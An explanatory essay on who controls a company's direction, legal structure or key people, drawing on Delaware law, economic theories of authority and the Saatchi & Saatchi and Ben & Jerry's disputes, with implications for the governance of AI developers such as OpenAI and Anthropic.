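# Legal form or key people: what controls a company's direction, and what this means for AI developers

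## What legal control of a company is, and the two views in dispute

Control of a company is the power to decide what it does, including which products it builds, what risks it takes and what it will refuse to do for money. Company law divides that power among shareholders, directors and executives, and founders can change the division when they write the company's founding documents. People disagree about how much those documents matter. Some think that those who run a firm and hold its know-how decide its direction, and that the documents are a formality. Others think that the documents bind those individuals, and that a company that depends on a few people has a weakness that only rules can fix. The question now matters in practice for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, because several of them have offered their legal structure as a safeguard.

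### Who holds which power

Delaware company law governs many large American firms, including the operating companies of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Under this law, shareholders elect the directors, who act together as a board to manage the company or oversee the people who do. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them.

Shareholders vote on directors every year. Under Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. If a company skips the election, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, or the whole board, between elections without giving a reason. However, shareholders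 normally need cause to remove directors who serve staggered terms, and if one class of shares has its own right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Shareholders have no general right to give the company orders, so if they dislike its strategy, their main remedy is to change the board.

The charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rights. Under Delaware Code's *Formation*, the charter can simply state that the company may do anything lawful. But founders may write in a narrower purpose, limits on the board's powers, or a requirement for larger majorities. They may also create supervoting shares, which carry far more votes than their part of the company's value, so a founder with a small stake can outvote everyone else. Another class of share might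 elect several directors but have no claim on profits.

Under Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board must first propose any change to the purpose in the charter, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding votes must then approve it. Neither side can amend the charter against the other's will, as the law textbook site Open Casebook explains. But the same shareholders elect the board, so a determined majority can in time obtain the consent of both. A written mission is safer where the charter requires a larger majority, or where a separate class of shares must agree before anyone can weaken its rights.

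### Duties, and who can enforce them

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. According to the State of Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce loyalty much more strictly than care. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Courts find a breach of care only for gross negligence, and a charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty. Fiduciary duty is therefore a strong check on self-dealing but does little to limit directors' choice of direction. In an ordinary company,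 shareholders sue to enforce these duties, often through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' money, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose named in the charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* makes this duty easy to satisfy. An informed and disinterested decision meets the standard unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The people the purpose is meant to help have the most reason to complain if it is neglected, but the directors owe them no enforceable duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they usually have a financial interest in the company's profits. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is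 less.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. A nonprofit that owns or controls a business is called a nonprofit parent. Investors in the business can share in its profits, but The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains that they typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who sits there. This arrangement can make the nonprofit a mission guardian, meaning a person or body with legal power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns.

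### The two views

Legal control of a company is what *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls formal authority, the legal right to make decisions. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever has the legal right to make them.

The key-people view is that real authority belongs to the individuals who run a firm and hold its know-how, whatever its legal documents say. Its best version accepts that boards have the legal right to dismiss executives but holds that using it would often do too much damage. The legal scholars Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, based their case on a period in which the law and the market had moved against chief executives. Independent directors made up about 20% of American boards in 1950 and about 75% in 2005. The share of large companies in the S&P 500 index with staggered boards,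 which make directors harder to replace, fell from 60% in 2000 to 11% in 2020. Yet some chief executives kept ignoring their boards and shareholders. Hamdani and Kastiel's explanation is that investors believe nobody else can produce the same returns. Whether or not that belief is true, even an honest director who cares only about shareholders will hesitate to discipline the chief executive, because the shareholders would bear the loss. If this explanation is right, adding independent directors will not solve the problem.

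The small shareholdings of some well-known chief executives fit this account. In *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Chen Wang put Elon Musk's stake in the carmaker Tesla at about 12.8% and Jensen Huang's in the chipmaker Nvidia at about 3.5%, both far below a majority. A team can have the same kind of power as a famous leader. Skilled staff are a critical resource, meaning one a firm cannot easily replace, and economists have modelled how control over access to such a resource gives people power that no document grants. Staff use that power through an exit threat, which is a credible threat to leave and work elsewhere.

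Hamdani and Kastiel also limit the claim. Their theory gives a star executive a great deal of freedom, but the executive loses power when the market loses faith in them. Investors will also stop tolerating misconduct once the expected harm exceeds what the executive adds.

The legal-form view is that charters, boards, voting rights and duties enforceable in court set real limits on what key people can do. It concerns who may act for the company and who can stop them, and it accepts that the business judgment rule leaves strategy to directors. Once a board has dismissed an executive, that person can no longer sign the company's contracts or spend its money, and a court will back the board if it followed the rules. Key people also seem to value legal rights. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that founders whom investors see as critical use their bargaining power to obtain supervoting shares before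 a company goes public. Of the technology companies that listed in 2021, 46.6% had share classes with unequal votes. These founders probably did have power before they had the shares, as believers in key people can argue. But they keep the extra votes until somebody changes the charter, even if their reputations collapse within a year.

People who hold the legal-form view usually also warn about key-person risk, the harm a firm would suffer if one or a few individuals left, died or changed their aims. This warning could be sound even if the key-people view is correct. It would then be more urgent, because the company's mission would last only as long as a few people's intentions.

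Delaware's lawmakers and judges have disagreed about whether influence without votes should count as control. In litigation over Musk's pay, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick treated Musk as a controller for that transaction because of his sway over Tesla's board, as Wang recounts. In 2025, the state legislature narrowed the definition. To count as a controlling stockholder because of such influence, a person now needs managerial authority and at least a third of the voting power. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on February 27, 2026, as Bell, Kristy and colleagues reported in *Open for Business*, and Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21* notes that the court confirmed the new definition. An executive with a stake like Musk's could therefore dominate a board without meeting that definition. Such an executive would still owe the ordinary duties of an officer, but the stricter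 rules for controllers would not apply. The change doesn't refute the key-people view and, if anything, leaves more real authority outside the legal definition of control.

The key-people view is weakened if a board, shareholder or court imposes a decision on key people who oppose it and are free to leave, and the decision holds while the business survives. It is also weakened if companies with similar leaders and staff behave differently because their charters differ. The legal-form view is weakened if people with a clear legal right use it properly, and the key people then reverse the result or leave the winners with little more than the legal entity. Periods without conflict are poor evidence for either view, because the board may be powerless, the chief executive may be obedient, or the two may simply agree. Open conflicts and unplanned departures or deaths provide more useful evidence.

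### Three questions inside the word "control"

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "control" for several kinds of power. It helps to ask separately who chooses the company's direction day to day, who can remove whom, and who can leave and what they can take with them.

The law is least specific about day-to-day direction. Delaware law requires that the business run "by or under the direction of" the board, and the words "under the direction of" allow executives to make nearly every decision while directors review a few. Someone who looks only at day-to-day direction will tend to favor the key-people view, because executives are visibly in charge almost all the time.

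The law is most exact about removal, which depends on counting votes. Directors can vote to dismiss an executive, and shareholders can vote to dismiss a director. A chief executive who has set a company's course for a decade can lose the job in one meeting. This power matters even when nobody uses it, as long as the executive believes somebody might.

The law protects an individual's freedom to leave. Any officer or director of a Delaware company may resign at any time by giving notice. They take their skills, reputation and relationships with them, and colleagues or clients may follow. The company keeps what it owns, such as its brand, patents and cash. An AI developer also keeps its contracts for computing power and its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. How much a departure hurts depends on how much of the company's value leaves with its people. In an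 advertising agency, that may be most of it. The effect on an AI developer is harder to judge, because the weights stay but the people who know how to build the next model can leave.

A board's right to remove an executive gives it less control if the executive can take half the firm along. The threat to leave is weaker, in turn, if the departing staff would have to rebuild from nothing. Two observers can therefore disagree about who controls the same company because one is thinking of the board's power to remove executives and the other of the staff's power to leave.

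### Why AI developers are a hard test

OpenAI and Anthropic have made legal form part of their case for public trust. OpenAI's *Built to Benefit Everyone* described its 2025 restructuring as keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". According to OpenAI's *Our Structure*, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described an independent body that can select and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic wrote that this trust and the company's public benefit status help align its governance with its mission. Musk's xAI, by contrast, spent about a year as a public benefit corporation and then became an ordinary one, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation comparing the main developers'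 legal forms.

The same presentation identifies a limit that applies even if the legal-form view is correct. A legal structure can let people committed to a mission make decisions about safety, but it does not determine what they decide. A trustee or nonprofit director with every necessary power may still judge a dangerous product acceptable.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the more damaging criticism that AI developers guarded against the wrong people. Their structures weaken shareholders, but the groups with the most leverage are researchers and the large technology firms that supply computing power. Both can cripple a developer by withdrawing, and both often hold stakes that pay off if profits grow. The chapter relies heavily on OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which the board's dismissal of the chief executive was reversed within days, and it acknowledges that its account of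 what happened inside is speculative. It also predates OpenAI's restructuring. But its argument about incentives does not depend on those details and applies to any developer that pays scarce staff in shares.

Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 Update* (2026), written by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a nonprofit safety committee that supposedly has an effective right to halt the release of a model. If legal form controls the company's direction, regulators and the public should study the wording of that right, who sits on the committee and who can replace its members. If key people control it, the wording matters much less than whether OpenAI's executives and engineers would obey an order to stop, and what they could do elsewhere if they refused.

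## Saatchi and Saatchi: the investors removed the founder and much of the business followed him

In December 1994, investors in Saatchi & Saatchi, the British advertising group, forced out its chairman and co-founder, Maurice Saatchi. They had the legal power to remove him, and the board gave in. Within a month, seven senior executives and several large clients had also left, and Saatchi was setting up a rival agency. Economists who doubt that owning a company means controlling it often cite the case, though the old company kept more of its business than they suggest.

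### The dismissal and the departures

Maurice Saatchi and his brother Charles founded the agency in London in 1970, and mergers made it the largest in the world. It also bought consulting firms and other businesses at high prices, and was deep in debt when recession came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits*. By the end of 1994 the shares had fallen about 97% from their 1987 peak, The Independent reported.

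American funds held about 30% of the shares. David Herro, a fund manager at Harris Associates in Chicago, led them, and his group had already pushed Charles Saatchi off the board. In November 1994, the company consulted large shareholders about giving Maurice a package of share options worth about £5 million. The British fund manager M&G, which owned more than 5% of the company, refused to support it. An M&G manager told The Independent that the package was among the most generous for any chairman, while the shares were among the market's worst performers.

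Zingales (2000) wrote in *In Search of New Foundations* that shareholders then voted the package down at a general meeting, but newspapers at the time gave a different account. German (1994) reported in *Dissidents force out Maurice Saatchi* that the dissidents claimed the support of more than 40% of the shares and threatened to call a special shareholders' meeting unless the board removed Saatchi. The board met on December 16, and that evening, without a shareholder vote, the company announced that he had stepped down as chairman.

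The investors may have wanted to keep Maurice in some role. The company offered to make him joint president with Charles and chairman of Saatchi & Saatchi Worldwide, one of its operating agencies. Herro called him a "brilliant ad-man with no business sense", and the offer would have kept him in advertising while removing his control over the group's finances. For about two weeks, the plan seemed to be working. The Independent noted before Christmas that the predicted loss of clients had not happened, and praised Herro for saying what other shareholders thought.

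Saatchi quit the company on January 3, 1995. On January 9 three more executives resigned: Jeremy Sinclair, the acting chairman and creative head; Bill Muirhead, who ran the North American business; and David Kershaw, who ran the British one. The Independent reported that they said they had had enough of power politics by big shareholders. One departing executive wrote in a resignation letter, "I am not leaving the company. The company has left me."

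Four more senior executives left on January 11. They had worked on accounts including British Telecom, Gillette, Schweppes and the National Lottery. That night the group lost the accounts of British Airways and Mirror Group, the newspaper publisher. The group's shares had already fallen to 107.5p that day, half a penny above their lowest point of the previous year, according to *Saatchi shares set for battering* (Shepherd, 1995). The confectionery company Mars left as well. Its owners, John and Forrest Mars, had written to the group beforehand threatening to withdraw their business if Maurice Saatchi went.

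The old company's managers said they would fight attempts by the departing executives to help Saatchi's new venture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Rival Agency Is Next Chapter In the Saatchi Saga*. The new agency, M&C Saatchi, still opened in 1995, with Sinclair, Muirhead and Kershaw among its founders.

### How much the old company lost

Zingales wrote that the original firm was severely damaged and that much of it "broke off". The loss appears smaller in the company's own figures. When the company reported its 1994 results, its chief executive, Charles Scott, said the accounts lost through the brothers' departure made up about 6% of worldwide revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Saatchi Announce 69% Increase In Profits*. Revenue was £775.4 million, so those accounts brought in roughly £47 million a year.

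That was still a lot of money for a group whose pre-tax profit was £32.4 million. Scott kept on the staff who had worked on the Mars account to look for other confectionery and pet-food clients, so the group did not make the savings that normally follow the loss of an account. Profit had risen by 69% in 1994, before the departures, and Scott warned that the turmoil would affect 1995.

Scott had good reason to make the loss look small. The worldwide total also included Bates, a second advertising network, and Zenith, which bought advertising space for clients, so the loss was probably a larger share of revenue at the agency that carried the Saatchi name. But even if the group's true loss was twice as high, it kept nearly nine-tenths of its revenue.

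The group also kept the right to use the Saatchi & Saatchi name for its agency, although the holding company renamed itself Cordiant in March 1995. In 1997 Cordiant split in two. The French group Publicis bought the Saatchi & Saatchi half in 2000, and the agency still has offices in 76 countries. The other half kept the Cordiant name and was the world's eighth-largest advertising group in 2001. Its British rival WPP bought it in 2003. Both sales came too long after 1994 to blame on Maurice Saatchi's departure alone.

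M&C Saatchi, which key people built to escape Saatchi and Saatchi's shareholders, also survived, but it eventually sold shares to outside investors and now has to answer to them. Its revenue in 2025 was £205 million, and in April 2026 the stock market valued it at £150 million, according to City AM's *M&C Saatchi profit slumps amid Iran war warning and ‘softer’ UK market*. Harwood Capital, an investment firm with about 6% of the shares, was reportedly pushing for the company to sell its businesses one by one. By September, Harwood held 9.09% of the votes, according to Investegate's *Holding(s) in Company* (2026).

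In 1994 the shareholders used their legal right to decide who chaired the company and what he earned, but they had no right to decide where its executives worked or which agency British Airways hired. It is hard to say whether they were wrong to act, because nobody can know what the shares would have been worth if Saatchi had stayed. Herro believed that Saatchi's spending would eventually have crippled the company.

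### Power from owning assets

The standard economic account of why ownership gives power is the property-rights theory, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in papers published in 1986 and 1990. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can write one that covers every future event, so somebody must decide what happens in the cases a contract doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart called the right to make those decisions the residual right of control, and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset.

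Suppose a printer works on someone else's press, and a rush order worth £100 arrives that no contract covers. Neither the printer nor the press's owner can fill it without the other. If they bargain and split the money evenly, each gets £50. If the printer owned the press, she could fill the order alone and keep the full £100.

Ownership also affects what people do before they bargain. A printer who expects to give up half of any gain has less reason to spend months learning the quirks of that press. The theory can therefore explain why companies pay billions to merge when they could sign a contract instead. A merger changes who owns the assets, and so who has more power in bargains that nobody foresaw.

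The theory works well for a factory. The owner can deny a worker the use of a machine, so a worker whose skills fit only that machine will usually obey. Saatchi & Saatchi's shareholders had little they could withhold in this way. Through the company, they controlled its offices, contracts and brand, but an advertising executive can rent another office, and the brand was also the founder's surname. Zingales quoted the economist John Kay's remark that a visitor from another planet, watching how people in a firm behaved, would guess that the senior managers owned it.

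### Power from access to people and clients

Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, both then at the University of Chicago, argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that a firm can also give people power by regulating access to a critical resource, and that this can work better than giving them ownership. Access means the ability to use the resource or work with it. The resource could be a machine, an idea, a group of clients or a talented person.

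Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrated the paper's argument with a stockbroking firm. The firm gives a new broker a list of possible clients. She has no power at first, because the firm can hand the list to someone else. If she turns the names into loyal clients, she becomes hard to replace and can bargain for a share of the profits. Her power depends on doing that work, whereas an owner has power even if she does nothing. This is one of the paper's two reasons for preferring access over ownership. The other is that ownership can discourage people from specializing, because an owner who fits her asset closely to one firm's needs gives up some of what it could earn elsewhere.

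Once the broker succeeds, she could leave the firm and take the clients with her. She will stay only if the firm adds something she can't easily get elsewhere, such as good analysts, a strong reputation or colleagues she relies on. Economists call this a complementarity, meaning that the two sides produce more together than apart.

Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, applied the idea to Maurice Saatchi. Clients and colleagues had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. Their ties to the rest of the company were weaker. His talent therefore gave him control over his colleagues' talents and the client relationships, which the company needed. No document had granted him that control, and the board could not cancel it.

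Saatchi left with others, and a group leaving is far more dangerous to a firm than one person leaving. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2000) explains why with a model of a watchmaker who has a superior technique and employs two people, Pietro and Ram. Each person who works with the watchmaker produces 1 unit. Anyone who steals the technique copies it imperfectly and produces 0.75. The town has room for only one watch business, so the team that makes more takes the whole market.

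If both employees deal only with the watchmaker, neither can profit by leaving. Pietro alone would produce 0.75 and lose to the watchmaker, who alone would produce 1. But if Ram reports to Pietro and has learned to work only with him, Ram will follow when Pietro leaves. Together they produce 1.5 and beat the watchmaker. Pietro pays Ram 0.375 and keeps 1.125. If he had stayed, he would have earned only 0.75, which is half of what he produces himself plus a quarter unit from Ram's work.

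Pietro's copy of the technique is worse than the original, so his advantage comes from the loyalty of the person below him. Muirhead and Kershaw each ran a large part of Saatchi & Saatchi, and their staff and clients dealt with them more than with the board. The model may also explain why law and consulting firms, whose client relationships are hard to protect, tend to be flat partnerships. The chance to become an owner keeps people from leaving with the clients.

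Rajan and Zingales argue that the directors should have acted much earlier, before the fight over Saatchi's pay. A board that wanted more of the profits for shareholders should have involved itself in who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that the relationships belonged to the company as a whole. By leaving this to management, the directors gave away power they later needed. Chicago Booth compared them to a venture capitalist, whose job includes moving a founder out of the central position before outside investors take over. In *The Corporation in Finance*, Rajan (2012) later made replaceability central to his account of how firms raise money. He argues that a founder who wants outside finance has to commit to making the firm's staff replaceable, herself included.

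A board that follows this advice and decides who may speak to clients could annoy the people it hopes to keep, and Rajan and Zingales accepted that such close involvement might not be worthwhile. In that case, they wrote, owners will have to share more of the profits, for example through shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years. Saatchi's option package may have been partly a payment of this kind, though the investors saw it as a reward for failure.

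### Why owners usually accept what managers choose

The shareholders had tolerated the Saatchi brothers' decisions for years before they intervened. Aghion and Tirole explain such tolerance in terms of who knows what. In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the formal authority to choose among several projects, while an agent, such as a chief executive, can only recommend one. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. At least one project would be disastrous, so someone who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

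Suppose the principal becomes informed with probability 0.2 and the agent with probability 0.8. In 20% of cases, the principal is informed and picks the project she likes best. In another (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64%, only the agent is informed, and the principal accepts his recommendation. In the remaining 16%, neither is informed and no project goes ahead. The principal has formal authority over every decision, but the agent has real authority over 64% of them.

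She accepts his choice because she would do worse by rejecting it. Suppose her favorite project is worth 100 to her, and the agent's favorite is worth 60 to her on average. Aghion and Tirole call this ratio of 0.6 the congruence between her interests and the agent's. Before counting the cost of gathering information, she can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.64 × 60 = 58.4 if she accepts his recommendations whenever she is uninformed, but only 20 if she rejects them all.

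Open conflict will also be rare. In a simple version of the model, congruence is the probability that both sides prefer the same project. With these numbers, the principal would overrule an informed agent in only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. The agent makes a proposal in 80% of cases, so the principal would reject about one proposal in twelve. An outsider who saw a board reject so few proposals might conclude that it had no power, even though it overruled the chief executive whenever it knew of a project it preferred.

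The principal stops accepting the agent's choices if their interests diverge far enough. The calculation above works because his favorite project is worth something to her on average. If it would lose her money on average, she does better by blocking it and doing nothing. Even before that point, the further their interests diverge, the more reason she has to investigate. She can also use her authority without knowing much, by refusing to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that she can check and that rules out the worst option.

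A better-informed principal also defers less often, but an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. The table uses the same values of 100 and 60, and the drop in the agent's effort in the last row is illustrative.

| Chance principal is informed | Chance agent is informed | Principal decides | Agent decides | Nothing happens | Expected value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
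| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 58.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 70% | 24% | 6% | 84.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 79.0 |

Aghion and Tirole list several things that raise a subordinate's real authority even when the superior keeps all the formal authority. A superior who oversees too many people or activities can't examine each of them. Urgency leaves less time to check a proposal before approving it. A superior may also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which encourages subordinates to take the initiative. Better measurement of performance allows the firm to reward results, so the subordinate works harder and the superior has less need to check. Having several superiors can also weaken supervision. If there are ten equal owners, each does all the work of her own investigation but receives a tenth of the benefit, so each may leave it to the others.

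At least two of these factors were present at Saatchi & Saatchi. The M&G manager said his firm had investments in 750 companies, which is overload by any standard, and ownership was spread across many funds. Herro's campaign reduced the second problem by uniting a large block of votes. The dispute also concerned pay and past results, which outside investors can judge about as well as any advertising executive. An option package is a direct transfer from shareholders to the chairman, so their interests were almost completely opposed. These are the conditions in which the model predicts that shareholders will use their formal authority.

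Aghion and Tirole's theory explains why boards defer to executives who know more, but not what happened after the investors removed Saatchi. In their basic model, the agent has no reason to quit, because every decision leaves him at least as well off as doing nothing. They note that quitting would matter in a version where the principal's favorite project badly hurts the agent. Saatchi's dismissal was such a case, and he could work elsewhere. Rajan and Zingales explain why a board that stops deferring to an executive may then lose much of the business.

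### Why advertising people and clients could move so easily

An advertising agency needs little equipment, and by the 1990s it was fairly easy to raise money for a new one. Clients paid in large part for the judgment of particular people. Maurice Saatchi was an active senior contact for Mars, British Airways, Procter & Gamble and the tobacco company Gallaher, according to The Independent, and one executive called him "a major competitive edge" in winning new business. The people who made the advertisements left at nearly the same time as the people who knew the clients, so a company such as British Airways could change agencies and keep working with many of the same people.

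Other parts of the business were harder to move. Around the time Saatchi left, Mars was returning some of its brands to Zenith, the old group's media buyer. Marketing Week's *Zenith regains 5m from Mars* (1995) reported that media buying was thought to be contractually separate from the creative work, and that Mars had apparently made its decision before the crisis peaked. Even so, a client could leave the group's creative agencies and stay with its media buyer. The National Lottery, reportedly the agency's biggest purely British client, said it had no current intention of reviewing its account, although people who worked on it had resigned. International reach was also slow to build. In 1995 even the old group gave up developing one of its European networks separately and merged it into Bates, because this was taking longer than expected.

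Rajan and Zingales thought a technology company could protect itself better if it innovated quickly and had a large core of staff who were used to working together. By the time a departing group had filled the gaps in its team, the technology it took might be out of date. AI researchers can change employers as freely as advertising executives, but the pace of their field might give the company they leave some of the same protection.

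However, factories and patents are not always enough. In 1968 Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor to found Intel. Shortly before they left, a scientist in Moore's department had discovered a new way to make memory chips, which became an important part of Intel's plans. Fairchild kept its plants and legal rights, but Intel became one of the world's most profitable companies while Fairchild declined into obscurity.

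## Ben and Jerry's: a mission board protected by contract

When Unilever, the British consumer goods group, bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to a board that it did not choose. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years, but fought publicly from 2021. By early 2026 all the independent directors were gone. Maurice Saatchi took clients and colleagues with him when he left, but the Ben & Jerry's directors had no such following, so nearly all their power came from the contract.

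### What each side got in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in 1978 and kept control through a dual-class share structure after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever paid $326 million for the company, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the terms in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever became the only shareholder, and the company became a close corporation, a form in which Vermont law lets shareholders restrict the board's powers by agreement. Unilever's appointees held two of the 11 board seats, one of them reserved for the chief executive. Independent directors, called Class I directors, held the other nine and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove a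 Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to.

The board had "primary responsibility" for preserving the company's historical social mission and for protecting the brand. It could block the chief executive's plans for new products, product standards, marketing or use of the trademark if a majority reasonably judged them inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. It also decided how to divide the company's charitable giving, much of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

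Unilever kept control of finance, operations and every other matter that the agreement did not assign to the board, which Grossman and Hart call the residual right of control. It also appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee answered, after consulting one or two directors in good faith. The board could veto some of what the staff did but couldn't give them orders.

Unilever's lawyers presented the arrangement as permanent. Its chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation later quoted him against Unilever in a court brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). According to the directors, they had used their powers to keep a Vermont factory open in 2008, resist cheaper ingredients and adopt standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They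 also considered suing Unilever at several points.

### The decision on the occupied territories

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s, in both Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. This was hard because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

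The announcement added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Fried and Reiter recount that the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, included that sentence against the board's wishes. The people who ran the website reported to him, so the directors had to give their objection to NBC News.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Senators criticized the company, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying its shares, urged Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

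Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the business in Israel and the territories to him, with rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. On July 1, the Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with the two Unilever appointees voting against. According to Fortune (2022), Unilever responded that the deal had already closed.

The two sides settled that December, and Zinger kept the business. Unilever promised to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and to pay $5 million to human rights groups. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably withhold its consent. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years for a Palestinian almond supplier. The directors did not stop the sale, but their right to bring a costly case probably helped them get money and new promises.

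### How the owner replaced the board

In November 2024, less than two years after the settlement, the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and refusing to pay the groups Mittal had chosen. An arbitrator had already found Unilever's refusal of her first choices reasonable. The directors later alleged that Unilever had also blocked a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because it named him.

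The dispute then extended to the chief executive, David Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. The directors allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told him in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." They also cite a performance review that criticized Stever for giving in to the board. In March 2025 Unilever told the directors it intended to replace him and gave them four days to respond. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily. Even if the directors are right that Unilever consulted them in bad faith, the contract left the final decision to Unilever.

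Greenfield gave up his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying that the independence promised in 2000 was gone, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and kept just under 20% of the shares.

Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's within days. A retroactive nine-year term limit disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and the other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the eight sitting directors had gone, leaving two linked to the owner, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The former directors called it a purge, while Magnum argued that making directors ineligible is different from removing them.

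Each side has also accused the other of misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports that Mittal sued Unilever in March 2026, alleging a campaign to intimidate her into leaving. Magnum has since called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

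### What the court let the directors enforce

On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors had sued on behalf of Ben & Jerry's because the company was a party to the merger agreement and the board was not. They argued that if they could not do so, only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could enforce Unilever's promises, so Unilever would have to sue itself.

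Castel accepted that the agreement's grant of authority to the board was "in tension" with its limits on the directors' power to sue. But he held that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors therefore had primary responsibility for the mission but could not sue in the company's name to defend it.

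Some claims survived. The directors can challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over payments missed under the 2022 settlement, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported. They had signed that settlement themselves, which may explain why these claims survived. The companies also agreed to let the payment claims proceed for now, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone owes the money.

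Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. It also signalled that it would replace its foundation, which had joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped funding the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The board had five members in October.

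That month Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give employees shares in it. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reported. Cohen said that he could only try to build public pressure, according to Boursorama's *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

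Control of daily operations mattered a great deal in this fight, as the key-people view would predict. Whoever ran the website and approved the posts could frustrate the board without overruling it. But the people with the longest experience of the company were also defeated. Stever sided with the board and lost his job, and neither founder could force Magnum to do anything. An ice cream company's factories, recipes and trademarks stay behind when its people go, so the threat to leave that worked at Saatchi & Saatchi was weak here.

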